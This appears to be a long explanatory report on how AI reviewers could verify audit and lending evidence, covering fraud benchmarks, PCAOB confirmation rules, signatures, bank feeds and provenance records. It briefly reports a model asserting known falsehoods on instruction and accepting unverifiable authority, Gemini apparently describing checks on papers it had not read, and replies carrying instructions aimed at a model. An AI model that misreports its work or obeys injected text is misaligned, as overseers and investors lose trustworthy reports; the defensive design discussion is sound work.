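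An AI reviewer also has no career that depends on keeping a client. This would matter in cases like BF Borgers, where staff copied old working papers and changed the dates. But the audit firm still wants the fee, and it writes the AI's instructions. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, was more willing than its recent predecessors to assert things it knew were false when instructed to, if it judged them fairly harmless. It also accepted unverifiable claims of authority somewhat more readily than Opus 5. An AI reviewer that raised an objection would at least leave a written record, and a partner who overruled it would have to explain the decision or delete the record. That protects investors only if someone outside the firm can inspect the record.

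### From matching ledgers to recognising fraud

Much older models were already good at comparing records. In their 2025 study, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a company's transactions and a financial statement. In a sample where each faulty statement contained one error, both models flagged every faulty statement and no correct ones. They did worse on the rest of the audit. GPT-4 named the type of error 89.9% of the time and found the right row 73.7% of the time, but its first choice of accounting standard was right only 26.2% of the time. It met the researchers' strict criteria at every stage in 4.1% of cases.

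Those errors were simple, such as a missing row or a wrong number, and the transaction records were reliable. *AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) instead used real deceptions from 84 companies that appeared in SEC enforcement cases. It tested eight GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models on three tasks. The last column below shows the score for giving the same answer every time.

| Task | What the model saw | GPT-5.5 | Best score | Same answer every time |
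|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did management correctly explain a change in profit? (34 cases) | The explanation, with original and corrected figures | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Is this passage from a company report misleading? (294 cases) | The passage alone | 4.1% | 24.5% | 100% |
| Which of five kinds of fraud was it? (295 cases) | A description of the misconduct | 52.2% | 52.2% | 37.3% |

The 100% and 4.1% results are less informative than they look, because every explanation in the first task was wrong and every passage in the second was misleading. A model that distrusted everything would have scored perfectly on both. The researchers did not include honest companies, so the scores don't measure false alarms. They also did not test human auditors.

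It is also doubtful whether anyone could have done well on the second task. One passage, from the newspaper group Tribune, reported that revenue grew by 2% in 2002. It was misleading because it did not mention that some of the group's newspapers had been inflating their circulation figures. DeepSeek's smaller model called it a straightforward description, and a human auditor with only that passage would probably have agreed. Liu and colleagues criticise the models for checking for false statements rather than omissions. The criticism is reasonable, but a reviewer who suspects an omission still needs other evidence to establish it.

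Comparing the first two tasks suggests how much that evidence helps. In the first, the models saw the corrected figures, which an auditor would not have had at the time of the fraud. They could then tell that the company's account did not fit those figures, though they often failed to identify the accounting trick. The tasks also differed in wording and subject, so the corrected figures may not explain the whole gap in performance.

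The third task is the fairest of the three, and GPT-5.5 did only moderately well on it. Always choosing the most common category, improper timing of revenue, would have scored 37.3%. Some of the categories overlap, so not every wrong answer was a serious mistake. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's smaller model made the same mistake on the Tribune case. Both put it in the revenue category, apparently because the description mentioned "fictitious sales", whereas the researchers had classed it as a misleading narrative. In another case, both judged a bank's report misleading because its loans exceeded its total assets, but the actual fraud involved hidden losses and fictitious loans. A forger who kept the figures consistent might have fooled both models. The two models disagreed about a passage from the company MQ Associates, which DeepSeek's model recognised as misleading and GPT-5.5 considered balanced.

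Evidence from working audits would be more useful than any of these scores. KPMG's trial, in which 100 agents reviewed the same listed company as a human team, has the right basic design, and the firm reportedly judged the agents nearly as good as its auditors. But an audit of one company can show which team is easier to deceive only if the files contain forgeries and someone knows where they are. A firm could give both teams the same staged forgeries, mixed with genuine documents. It would need to count both the forgeries each team accepted and the genuine documents each rejected, and let both teams call the bank.

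## Asking the source directly: the rules for confirmations

A reviewer who cannot tell from a bank statement whether the £10 million exists can ask the bank. Since 1939, US auditors have had to ask a company's customers what they owe, a rule the profession adopted after auditors missed fake inventory and receivables at the drug wholesaler McKesson & Robbins. The current rules are in the PCAOB's *AS 2310*, which applies to fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025. Lenders and compliance reviewers don't have to follow it, but they could follow much the same steps.

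The standard does not mention AI. Under it, the auditor must select the items to confirm, send the requests and receive the replies. The company's internal auditors can help only with other parts of the process. An audit firm's own AI system could presumably do this work as the firm's tool, with a person still responsible. An AI product run by the party under review could not, because that would repeat what Satyam's auditors did when they let management deliver the requests and return the replies.

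### What to ask, and whom

Auditors must confirm significant balances of cash held by others and money owed by customers, or else read them directly in the source's own records. An AI reviewer is well suited to choosing which accounts to confirm because it can read the whole ledger and pick out, for example, an account with a large, steady balance and almost no payments. This requires only the ledger and the payment records, and no special authority.

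The company supplies the list of accounts, so the reviewer can't select an account that someone left off it. The PCAOB therefore tells auditors to consider asking the bank about its other dealings with the company, such as credit lines, other debts and guarantees. A bank asked about one account number will probably answer only about that account.

The source has to know the answer, and the auditor should consider anything that might bias the source. In its release explaining the standard, PCAOB (2023) repeats an earlier staff warning that employees of a business may give in to pressure to sign something false if the company is its main customer or supplier. An AI reviewer can search company registers for shared directors and addresses, but that would miss a friendship like the one behind Wirecard's false letters. The reviewer should therefore also ask who else must hold a record of the money.

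Management sometimes advises an auditor on whom to ask, for example by saying that a certain customer never replies to confirmation letters. The PCAOB points out that management may have its own reasons for not wanting the letter sent. A model trained to be helpful might cross that customer off, so it should be instructed to treat the remark as one more claim by the company under review.

### An address the company cannot edit

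Under the standard, the auditor should "determine that the confirmation requests are properly addressed", but the standard does not specify how. According to the PCAOB, the company typically provides the addresses, and some auditors check some or all of them against the addresses or email domains on the source's website. The board called this step critically important but kept the examples out of the rule, in case auditors read them as the only acceptable methods.

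Checking addresses can be useful even if, as one commenter argued in opposing any specific requirement to do so, it would not deter people intent on deceiving auditors. The check would have exposed Wasendorf's post office box at Peregrine whether or not he expected it.

AI reviewers need to follow a stricter rule and take contact details only from sources that the reviewed party cannot edit. For a bank, the source could be the financial regulator's public register, or contacts that the audit firm has established and tested itself. For a telecom carrier, an official company register gives the legal name and registered office, and the carrier's own website gives its email domain and switchboard number.

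The company's customer list is not a reliable source of contact details for confirmations, because the company's staff can change it. Neither is a shared contact database that accepts emailed corrections from anyone. A web search is only slightly better, since whoever registers a lookalike domain can also build a website for it.

The system needs permission to read the register and a mail tool that blocks confirmation requests to any address not listed there. This block should be outside the language model. If the model is only instructed to check addresses, a line on the invoice saying that the customer's accounts department has moved might lead it to skip the check. A person, or a separate process that has no access to the company's papers, should add new entries to the register.

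Looking up a customer's address in a company register can fail in two fairly ordinary ways. The system may match on a name and find the wrong company, which searching by registration number would mostly prevent. Or the register may have no entry for a small foreign customer, and someone under deadline pressure may allow the supplied address as an exception. It would be better to follow the standard, under which an auditor who can't properly identify a customer gives up on confirming that item and uses other procedures.

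### Sending the request

The auditor should send the request directly to the source and receive the reply directly from it. If the source sends its reply to the company by mistake, the auditor should ask the source to send it again, and should count the item as unanswered if nothing arrives. An AI reviewer needs a mailbox that the company can't read. A compliance product that sends its questions through the company's email server doesn't meet this requirement, even if every address is correct.

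It also needs the company to authorise the bank's reply, as Peregrine eventually did, because a bank will not normally discuss an account with a stranger. If the company refuses unreasonably or without explanation, the auditor should become considerably more sceptical, according to CalCPA (2026), an article for Californian accountants.

Even with permission, the source may not answer. Several commenters reminded the PCAOB that outsiders have no legal duty to reply, and many banks and other companies now tell customers to ignore unsolicited messages about their accounts. An email from an unfamiliar automated sender asking a customer how much it owes looks a lot like phishing. The customer, like the auditor, needs to verify who it is dealing with, and should look up the audit firm's contact details independently before answering.

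### Blank forms and silent agreement

A request can state the balance and ask the source to agree, or it can leave a blank for the source to fill in. The blank form may give more reliable evidence, because the source has to look up the figure. But it also takes more effort, so fewer sources may reply.

The earlier formula for *f*, the chance that a dishonest company's false evidence gets through, can include this. It combined *i*, the chance of interception, with *c*, the chance of collusion. Let *r* be the chance that an honest employee at the source signs a false balance without checking it. Then

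*f* = 1 − (1 − *i*)(1 − *c*)(1 − *r*)

With the earlier values of 0.08 and 0.02, and *r* = 0.2 for a form that states the balance, *f* is about 0.28. With a blank form, *r* is close to zero and *f* is 0.098. Suppose honest companies get replies to 80% of forms that state the balance and 60% of blank forms. A clean reply then has a likelihood ratio of 2.9 for the stated balance and 6.1 for the blank form, and lowers the chance of fraud from 5% to 1.8% and 0.9% respectively. On these invented numbers, a clean reply to a blank form is stronger evidence as long as the response rate for blank forms stays above about 28%.

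An AI reviewer could undo the benefit of a blank form by attaching the invoice to help the customer find the right entry. The invoice would give the customer the answer that the form asks for.

In a third type, the negative confirmation, the auditor asks the source to reply only if it disagrees. Anyone who stops the letter can deceive the auditor without forging anything, because the auditor takes silence as agreement. The PCAOB says such requests do not provide enough evidence on their own, and CalCPA reports that UK rules have banned them since December 2024.

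### How accurate are honest replies?

Much of the research on confirmations is old. Caster, Elder and Janvrin reviewed it in 2008, along with SEC enforcement cases, to help the PCAOB decide whether to change its rules. In some experiments, researchers sent confirmation requests with deliberately wrong balances. Many recipients did not report the error, and recipients were more likely to object to a mistake that hurt them than to one in their favour. The review also found that low response rates limited what auditors could learn about receivables.

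When a company inflates its sales, it overstates what a customer owes, so the customer has a reason to object. When it hides a debt, it understates what it owes a supplier, so even a supplier who skims the form has a reason to object. An honest source's interests therefore help the auditor, which makes carelessness somewhat less dangerous than *r* = 0.2 might suggest. But these experiments measured how carefully honest people read a form, not how often companies intercept requests or recruit accomplices.

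PCAOB inspectors found that some auditors had let company staff send or receive confirmations, and that others had not considered verifying where electronic replies came from. These findings come from audits chosen for inspection, so they don't show how common the mistakes are.

### Judging the reply

The PCAOB gives three examples of signs that someone may have intercepted or altered a confirmation:

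- The reply comes from a different address from the one on the request.
- It has no signature or anything else to identify the sender.
- It does not include the original request, the email chain or anything else to show that it answers the auditor's question.

Software can check all three signs in seconds, but a reply from a lookalike domain can pass them all. According to one account of that case, HPS wrote to addresses its borrower had supplied. If so, the replies would have come from those same addresses and could have included a signature and HPS's original email underneath. The three signs may catch someone who intercepts a correctly addressed request, but they are nearly useless when the auditor has written to the forger. An AI reviewer should therefore compare the reply's domain with the register as well as with the request.

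A reply comes from outside and could contain instructions aimed at the language model, so a simple program should extract the figure and date before the model reads the rest. The model may also accept an innocent explanation for a discrepancy too readily. If a customer reports owing $1.9 million and the ledger shows $2.4 million, a payment in transit is a plausible cause, but the auditor should find that payment. Two conflicting replies from one source, like those the NFA received about Peregrine in 2011, should go to a person, who can ask the source again through the registered contact.

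If the auditor gets no reply, or can't establish that a reply is reliable, the standard calls for alternative procedures. For receivables, these include examining later payments from the customer, shipping documents, purchase orders and signed contracts. Apart from the payments, these are all documents that the company has usually held, and the PCAOB has relaxed its new rule for testing electronic ones.

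A forger can therefore make sure that no reply arrives from the customer, instead of faking one, and then hand over a forged contract. Auditors can skip the confirmation request for receivables if experience suggests that nobody will answer, though they have to document the decision and, where the risk is significant, tell the company's audit committee. CalCPA treats a pattern of missing replies as a possible sign of fraud in itself. An AI reviewer should record "no reply" as a separate result and not change it to "confirmed" because of later documents. The best substitute for a reply is a later payment, provided the reviewer finds out whose account it came from.

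### Middlemen and direct access

Numerous US banks, and a growing number abroad, now answer auditors only through an electronic middleman, according to the PCAOB. Appendix B of the standard sets out what the auditor should do before using one:

1. Understand the middleman's controls against interception and alteration.
2. Determine whether those controls are well designed and actually working.
3. Find out whether the company could override them, for example because it owns part of the middleman or has a contract that gives it special rights.

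The auditor should not use the middleman if the company could override the controls. The same applies if the controls are weak, unless the auditor can address the risk by doing more than asking questions.

The middleman's contact list is probably its most valuable feature. If the middleman's controls include validating the addresses of banks and customers, the auditor may be able to rely on that work. If they don't, the auditor still has to check the addresses, because a secure channel can lead to a forger. Even on a validated list, one fake bank could deceive every auditor who uses the service.

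Some auditors judge the middleman by reading an accountant's report on its controls. An AI reviewer can read the report too, but the allegations about Delve's customers suggest why it should not rely on the signature alone. It would also need ownership records to address the third point, though a private contract between the company and the middleman might not appear in any database.

Many of the people recommending electronic confirmation services also sell them. Jogani argues in *Audit in an AI World* that AI has made screenshots, PDFs, emails and paper letters too easy to fake, and that authenticated electronic confirmation is becoming essential. Jogani is a regional head of the Thomson Reuters business that sells it. Circit, a competitor, presents its direct connection to banks as the model that the new US standards describe, but the PCAOB allows confirmation by paper, email or electronic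 service.

The sellers still have a reasonable case. Electronic confirmation ended Peregrine's fraud, and an auditor has little reason to prefer a letter that passes through a company's mailroom. CalCPA says the platforms have cut response times from two or three weeks to 24 to 72 hours, though it gives no source for those figures. These advantages do not reduce *c*, the chance of collusion.

Auditors can use direct access to the bank's website instead of a confirmation, but this is risky if the company supplies the link or login. Jogani says someone can build a working copy of a bank's website in an afternoon. CalCPA says a login shared by the client does not count as direct access, because the auditor can't be sure that the site is genuine or that every account is visible. An AI agent that browses the web should reach the bank through an address in its own register, with a login that the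 bank issued to the audit firm. If it follows a link in the company's email, it could read a false £10 million balance on a website the company built.

### Standards still in progress

The AICPA, the US accountants' professional body, sets the rules for audits of private companies and non-profits. Its new standard, issued on 13 July 2026 according to the AICPA's *SAS 150* (2026), generally requires auditors to confirm cash held by others. According to RSM's *AICPA issues new auditing standard on confirmations*, there are exceptions, and the standard expands the guidance on middlemen and electronic replies.

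SAS 150 also lets auditors satisfy confirmation requirements through direct access, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA updates audit standards related to external confirmations*. When the standard was still a proposal, EY (2025) recommended leaving direct access out of the definition of confirmation and treating it as an alternative. EY's suggestion would suit AI reviewers, because a system that records both as "confirmed" doesn't show whether the bank answered a question or the model looked at a web page.

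Most other countries base their rules on the standards of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which is revising its confirmation standard, ISA 505. The board discussed a first full draft in September 2026 and plans to open a public consultation in February 2027, according to the IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026). The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives early 2028 as the target for the final version.

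Papers published with the *Post-Implementation Review of ISA 540 (Revised)* by the AUASB, Australia's standard-setter, describe what the IAASB's staff proposed in June. Auditors would have to evaluate how using a middleman affects reliability, and consider any information suggesting that someone intercepted a request or reply. The papers also describe an IAASB proposal to delete a sentence in the general standards that lets auditors accept documents as genuine unless they have reason to believe otherwise. Auditors would instead address authenticity when they consider it significant in the circumstances. An auditor who sees nothing suspicious could still decide that authenticity isn't significant, so the change may have little effect in such cases.

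| Standard | Subject | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AS 2310 (PCAOB) | Confirmations | In force for fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025 |
| AS 1105, paragraph .10A (PCAOB) | Electronic information from the company | In force for fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, with testing relaxed |
| SAS 150 (AICPA) | Confirmations | Final; applies to periods ending on or after 15 December 2028, or earlier by choice |
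| ISA 240 (Revised) | Fraud | Final; applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026 |
| ISA 500 (Revised) | Audit evidence | Draft open for comment until 15 December 2026 |
| ISA 505 (Revised) | Confirmations | Draft due before the board in December 2026 |

### A telecom invoice with the wrong domain

Suppose a company borrows against its unpaid invoices, and the lender uses an AI reviewer to check them. One invoice is for $2.4 million, supposedly owed by Norvik, an invented telecom carrier whose real domain is norvik.example. The borrower gives a contact at norvik-carrier.example, a lookalike domain. The check could run as follows:

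1. The system extracts Norvik's legal name and registration number, the invoice number and the amount. It stores the supplied email address as a claim by the borrower, where the mail tool can't use it.
2. It looks up the registration number in the lender's own register, finds norvik.example and a switchboard number, and records that the domains differ.
3. It sends a blank form to Norvik's accounts department at the registered address. The form asks what Norvik owed this supplier on 30 September and on which invoices. It also asks whether Norvik has any connection with the other domain.
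4. It holds back new lending against the invoice and alerts a person at the lender. It does not alert the borrower.
5. When a reply arrives from norvik.example, the system compares the amount and invoice numbers with the borrower's schedule and passes any difference to the same person.

The mismatch could have an innocent explanation, since large carriers own many domains and some pay other firms to handle their invoices. Suppose 5% of borrowers are dishonest, 60% of those supply a lookalike domain, and 3% of honest borrowers supply a real but unregistered one. A mismatch then raises the chance of fraud from 5% to about 51%, which justifies further checking but not an accusation. If Norvik replies that it owes the $2.4 million and that the other domain belongs to its payments contractor, the check has delayed an honest borrower by a few days.

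If Norvik has never heard of the invoice, the lender should check with the borrower's other customers before raising the matter with the borrower. HPS reportedly went to its borrower first. The AI reviewer can prepare the requests to those customers at once, using registered contacts for every carrier on the schedule. A person should decide whether to stop lending altogether, since a wrong decision could ruin an honest company.

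If Norvik does not answer, the system should send a reminder and then have someone telephone the switchboard. After that, it could look for a payment from a bank account known to belong to Norvik. It should not seek confirmation from norvik-carrier.example, because a forger who controls that domain would promptly confirm the false evidence.

The AI reviewer can do most of this without new technology, but the lender may lack the authority for step 3. In programmes that keep the borrowing secret from customers, the contract may prevent the lender from contacting Norvik. The lender would have to negotiate the right to contact at least a sample of customers before making the loan. The check would also fail if an employee in Norvik's accounts department were colluding with the borrower, although the borrower would find it harder to control the reply to a question sent to the whole department than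 to one sent to a named person.

### Calling back

A telephone call can quickly settle whether an address is genuine, but only if the reviewer places the call, using a number from the register. The call can't replace the written reply, because the PCAOB counts an oral answer alone as no response.

In January 2024, a Hong Kong finance employee of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video call that someone else had arranged. The other participants appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues, but all of them were deepfakes, AI-generated imitations made from publicly available footage of company meetings. The employee made 15 transfers totalling about $25.6 million, according to Jogani, who does not name the firm.

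The employee had reportedly suspected that the original message was phishing, but the meeting removed the doubt. The meeting should have carried little weight, because the people who sent the message also ran the meeting. If a fraudster can fake a meeting nearly as reliably as a real finance chief can hold one, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, however lifelike the faces are. Calling the finance chief on a number from Arup's own directory would have been much stronger evidence, because the fraudsters could not have answered with a deepfake unless they had also taken over the line.

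US prosecutors have since alleged a larger series of such calls. An indictment unsealed in New York on 5 November 2026 accuses three men of helping to trick employees into wiring about $129 million between 2024 and 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026). They and others allegedly used technology to imitate the voices or images of company executives and of lawyers at major firms. Law360's *US Charges 3 Over $129M AI Scam Using Fake UK Lawyers* reports that some of the impersonated lawyers were British. Police arrested two of the men in Spain and one in the UK, and the US is seeking their extradition. The allegations have not been tested at trial.

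The lawyers are the most relevant detail for auditors, because an employee who doubts an unusual instruction from the chief executive may feel reassured when an outside lawyer seems to confirm it. If the same people impersonated both, the lawyer's apparent confirmation added no independent evidence.

An AI reviewer could make call-backs with a synthetic voice, but it would need a telephone tool that dials only registered numbers. It should ask the switchboard for a department rather than the person named on the invoice. It should never accept an incoming call as verification, because caller ID is easy to fake. Software can now imitate voices well, but the reviewer doesn't need to judge whether a voice sounds right.

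The people an AI reviewer calls to confirm a balance may not cooperate. A synthetic voice asking an accounts clerk about a $2.4 million debt sounds like the fraud that employers warn staff about, and a sensible clerk would hang up. For large balances, a person at the audit firm may have to make the call, or the AI reviewer could ask the clerk to call the firm back on a number the clerk has looked up.

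## Signed documents and direct data feeds

Asking the bank about the £10 million takes days and depends on someone there answering. The bank can instead digitally sign a statement once, which the company can then pass on but can't alter unnoticed. A data feed lets the reviewer's software read the balance directly from the bank's computers. Both methods can greatly reduce *i*, the chance that a dishonest company replaces the bank's answer with its own, but not *c*, the chance of collusion. The reduction in *i* depends on the reviewer knowing which signing key or computer belongs to the bank.

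### How a digital signature works

A digital signature is a number computed from a file. It has nothing to do with a picture of a handwritten signature, which anyone can paste into a PDF. The bank has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes. For a bank statement, the process runs like this:

1. The bank's software computes a fingerprint of the file, called a hash. Changing £1 million to £10 million would produce a completely different fingerprint.
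2. The software combines the fingerprint with the private key to make the signature, and attaches it to the file.
3. The reviewer's software computes the fingerprint of the file it received.
4. It uses the bank's public key to check that the signature matches this fingerprint.
5. It checks that the public key belongs to the bank and that nobody has revoked (cancelled) it.

In RSA, a widely used method, the signature *s* is the remainder after raising the fingerprint *h* to a secret power *d* and dividing by a large number *n*:

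*s* = *h*ᵈ mod *n*

The reviewer raises the signature *s* to a public power *e* and accepts the file if *s*ᵉ mod *n* equals the fingerprint *h*. With the toy values *n* = 33, *d* = 7 and *e* = 3, a fingerprint of 4 gives a signature of 16, because 4⁷ is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33. Anyone can check that 16³, or 4,096, leaves a remainder of 4. If the company edits the file and the fingerprint becomes 5, the check fails. A forger could work out *d* here because 33 is easy to factor into 3 × 11, but real keys commonly use an *n* of more than 600 digits.

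The fifth step is the easiest to get wrong. If the company supplies the public key along with the statement, it could have made both keys itself, and the reviewer would repeat Peregrine's mistake with the post office box. Reviewers normally rely on a certificate, in which an outside authority vouches that a key belongs to a named organisation.

A valid signature shows that a file has not changed since someone with access to the private key signed it, but *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that it does not show the contents are true. If Wirecard's trustee had digitally signed its false letters, every signature would have been valid. A company under audit can also choose which genuine documents to submit. It could hand over a signed bank statement from before it emptied the account, or leave out the one that shows a loan.

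### Bank statements and verifiable credentials

Auditors rank a bank statement below a confirmation from the bank because the company has handled the statement. A valid digital signature from the bank removes most of that objection. Some banks already sign their PDF statements, but there seems to be no reliable count of how many.

The software that checks a signature can miss changes to the signed document. In 2019, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum altered signed PDFs in ways that 21 of 22 desktop viewers failed to detect. Developers have since fixed many of these flaws, but an AI reviewer should still extract the balance only from the part of the file that the signature covers.

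A verifiable credential is a signed set of facts instead of a signed page. Slides from LF Decentralized Trust (2025), a Linux Foundation group, describe an issuer that gives the credential to a holder, who presents it to a verifier. The verifier uses a trust registry to help decide which issuers to accept. An employer could issue a salary credential to a borrower, and the lender's software could check the signature and read the salary without interpreting a payslip. The lender needs the registry because a borrower could otherwise invent an employer and sign the credential personally.

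The EU's digital identity wallet, an app for storing such credentials, was due in every member state by 24 December 2026. In September, *EUDI Wallet deadline nears as Europe's rollout picture remains uneven* (Burt, 2026) described readiness as uneven. By December, a Latvian official was saying that practically no country would meet the deadline, according to *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (Daily Baltic, 2026). The wallet will hold documents such as identity cards, driving licences and education records, so it should help verify identity sooner than bank balances. Because it will be optional, lenders will probably have to keep accepting scans.

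### Content credentials

Content credentials are signed records of a file's history, including which camera or program made it, whether AI was involved, and what edits followed. Their standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. The standard covers PDFs and Office files as well as photographs.

Adoption of C2PA credentials is growing, but files that carry them still seem to be uncommon. C2PA began certifying products in June 2025 and had certified 54 products from 31 companies by 14 May 2026, according to its *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026). Media Innovation's *来歴情報「C2PA」付き画像は5.8%* (2026) reports that Uravation, a Japanese AI training company, found credentials on 5.8% of the 31,734 images that people submitted to its free checking tool between September and November 2026. People probably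 submit images they already doubt, so this is a poor estimate for images in general and a worse one for bank statements.

A reviewer also has to know who signed. Checking tools label a credential "valid" if it is intact and "trusted" if the signer is also on C2PA's official list. An earlier, interim list admitted signers who had done little more than submit a certificate by email, according to Kaptur's *content provenance grows up four signals from the iptc toronto summit*. C2PA froze the interim list on 1 January 2026, but content signed with a certificate from that list while the certificate was valid still counts as valid under the older rules.

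An approved signer can sign something false even if no one has stolen its key. In September 2025, the photographer Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon camera would sign images it should not have signed. Nikon suspended its image authenticity service (PetaPixel, *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*, 2025) and said it would revoke every certificate it had issued (Digital Camera World, *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*).

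Revocation helps only if the reviewer's software checks for it. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, checked an AI image that Horshack had signed with the camera. After Nikon's revocation, one certified tool reported the signature as valid and another as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. C2PA's rules make the revocation check optional, partly to protect privacy.

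Golaszewski and colleagues also replaced the timestamp on a signed image without the tools detecting the change. An image from an Arizona government pilot passed verification in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. They conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for high-stakes uses such as financial disclosures. This seems right for auditors, who may have to defend a file years later. An auditor who accepts any signed document should save the verification result, the certificate and the revocation status on the day the document arrives.

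As with the label on GPT-4o images, a credential showing that an AI made a supposed bank statement would be a useful warning, but a missing credential means little. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots and most uploads remove credentials.

### Invoices registered with a tax authority

A growing number of countries require companies to send their invoices through a government system. Italy has required this for most domestic invoices between businesses since 2019. India's portal signs each invoice it registers and returns a reference number and a QR code. Under Poland's timetable, the largest companies had to join in February 2026 and most others in April. The United States has no national equivalent.

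Registration shows only that the supplier reported the invoice to the government, not that the customer agreed to pay or that the supplier delivered anything. But registering a fake invoice can be expensive, because the borrower may owe tax on it. In a country with a 20% sales tax, a borrower that registered the fake $2.4 million Norvik invoice would owe $480,000. This deters only borrowers who expect to pay their taxes. Exports are also usually exempt, so it might not have cost much to register invoices to foreign carriers like those in the HPS case.

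Registering an invoice with the tax authority is more useful if the customer can see the invoice and reject it. A rejection is strong evidence against the invoice, but silence is only as good as an unanswered negative confirmation request, since the customer may never have looked. The AI reviewer should query the tax authority's system at an address from the reviewer's own register, because a QR code on a forged invoice can lead to a fake website.

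### Bank data feeds

A bank data feed is a technical form of direct access, which AS 2310 allows instead of a confirmation. Typically, the company logs in on the bank's website and approves the connection. The bank then issues an access token, a digital pass that the reviewer's software presents each time it requests the balance and transactions. Open Banking Limited, which runs the UK's standard for such feeds, counted more than 15 million user connections in July 2025. Most belong to consumers and small businesses, so the figure is weak evidence about large audits.

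The company usually authorises the feed because the account is its own, though the trustee would have had to do so for Wirecard's escrow money. Letting the company do this is reasonable if the approval happens at the bank and the token goes straight to the reviewer. A good token limits the reviewer's software to reading the agreed accounts. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) explain in *AI Identity* that such a token can be traced to the person or organisation that granted it. They cite a survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran AI agents on shared keys, which make it hard to tell afterwards which agent read an account.

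The company often chooses which accounts to share, so it can leave out an overdrawn one. The reviewer should ask the bank to list every account under the company's registration number. It should also compare the holder's name and account number in the feed with those in the ledger, in case the company has connected an account that belongs to someone else.

The greatest danger is that the company can substitute another endpoint, the computer that responds to the software's requests. The company might send a link to a fake bank, or the connection service might let users add a bank that is not on its list. Encryption does not prevent this, because the owner of a lookalike domain can get a valid certificate for it. The audit firm should allow only endpoints on its own register, as it does with email addresses. Some feeds reach the auditor through the company's accounting software. This is not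 direct access, because that software commonly lets users import transactions from a file they made themselves.

A genuine feed can be better evidence than a confirmation because it shows transactions as well as a balance. If a company borrowed £10 million on 30 December and returned it on 2 January, a confirmation for 31 December would show nothing unusual, while the feed would show both transfers.

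### Wrong signers and unsigned files

Someone who steals a bank's private key can sign statements showing any balance until the bank discovers the theft and revokes the key. Stealing a key is probably much harder than editing a PDF, but one theft could compromise every customer's statements.

A forger doesn't need to steal a key if the reviewer accepts any valid signature. The people behind norvik-carrier.example could register a company called Norvik Carrier, get a genuine certificate in its name and sign their invoices with it. The signatures would pass every mathematical check. To detect the fraud, the AI reviewer would have to compare the signer's registration number with the real Norvik's. A program can do this more reliably than a language model, which might be misled by a familiar name beside the word "valid".

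Unsigned documents will be the more common problem. If a lender accepts both signed and unsigned statements, a forger will submit an unsigned one, and *f*, the chance of success, stays at 0.9 however secure the signatures are.

An unsigned bank statement is more suspicious if the bank is known to sign its statements. Suppose the bank signs all of them, 90% of honest companies pass on the signed original, and a dishonest company can produce a valid signature on a false balance only 2% of the time. An unsigned statement then raises the chance of fraud from 5% to 34%. If only one bank in ten signs and the reviewer doesn't know which ones do, the chance rises only to about 5.5%. A list of the banks that sign would therefore be useful even while most banks don't. When a statement from a listed bank arrives unsigned, it is sensible to ask for the original, since many honest people print and scan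 their statements, which removes the signature.

### Keeping the source attached to each fact

An AI reviewer can check a signature correctly and then lose the result. By the time "£10 million" reaches the final working paper, it may have passed through several models with nothing to show whether it came from the bank or from an upload. To prevent this, the system could store a record like this one with every fact it extracts:

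| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Fact | Closing balance of £10,000,000 on 31 December |
| Place in file | Page 2, last line |
| File fingerprint | Computed when the file arrived |
| Route | Uploaded by the company |
| Signature | None, although this bank signs its statements |
| Who could have changed it | The company |

Ordinary software, not the model, should fill in the last four fields from its own logs.

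In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) tested whether such records survive. They passed claims that lacked enough evidence through five small open-weight models in a row, each of which summarised the claim for the next. When the models passed on only text, 31.3% of the claims kept their meaning to the end. When each claim came with a record of its source, evidence and support, 95.7% kept it. With the same model at all five stages, the figures were 62.7% with text alone and 97.0% with the record.

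Part of this improvement may have come from the format. The models with records had to return a form with a separate box for the claim, which makes the claim easy to copy. Cao and Dou did not test the form without the source information. The models also damaged the records. Mistral, the fourth model in the mixed chain, returned a complete record only 64.6% of the time. Software that kept the record outside the model and reattached it afterwards would be safer.

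A claim can be traced to a file that is itself forged. In *ProvenanceTrace*, Saxena, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) split the answers of a financial AI system into 23,093 single claims and looked for support for each one in the system's data and logs. An AI judge found support for 87.4% of them. This method helps to catch invented figures, but a forged statement in the logs would have counted as support for a false balance. They also did not have people check the judge's findings or compare their method with another.

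*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, makes a related distinction between evidence that supports a conclusion and evidence that merely influenced it. A log may show that the model read the bank's reply before approving the £10 million, even if the reply gave a different balance. The survey also found that few systems report any protection against edits to their logs.

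### Receipts for what the AI did

An AI reviewer may also report checks it never made, as Gemini apparently did when it described defects in papers it had probably not read. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes a fairly simple defence. When a model asks to use a tool, such as a bank feed, the surrounding software runs the tool and writes a receipt. The receipt contains the tool's name, the time, fingerprints of the request and the result, and key facts such as the number of records found. The software protects each receipt with a code made from a secret key that the model never sees, then compares the model's report with the receipts.

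The title refers to zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that can prove a particular model produced an output. Basu objects that the proofs take minutes per question and that a correctly run model can still state something false.

Basu tested the receipts on 1,800 artificial scenarios in four languages. Of these, 1,200 contained a deliberate error, such as a tool call that never happened or a wrong count.

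| Method | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Receipts | 91% | 4% |
| Trained classifier | 68% | 10% |
| Comparing the answer with the tool's output | 52% | 18% |
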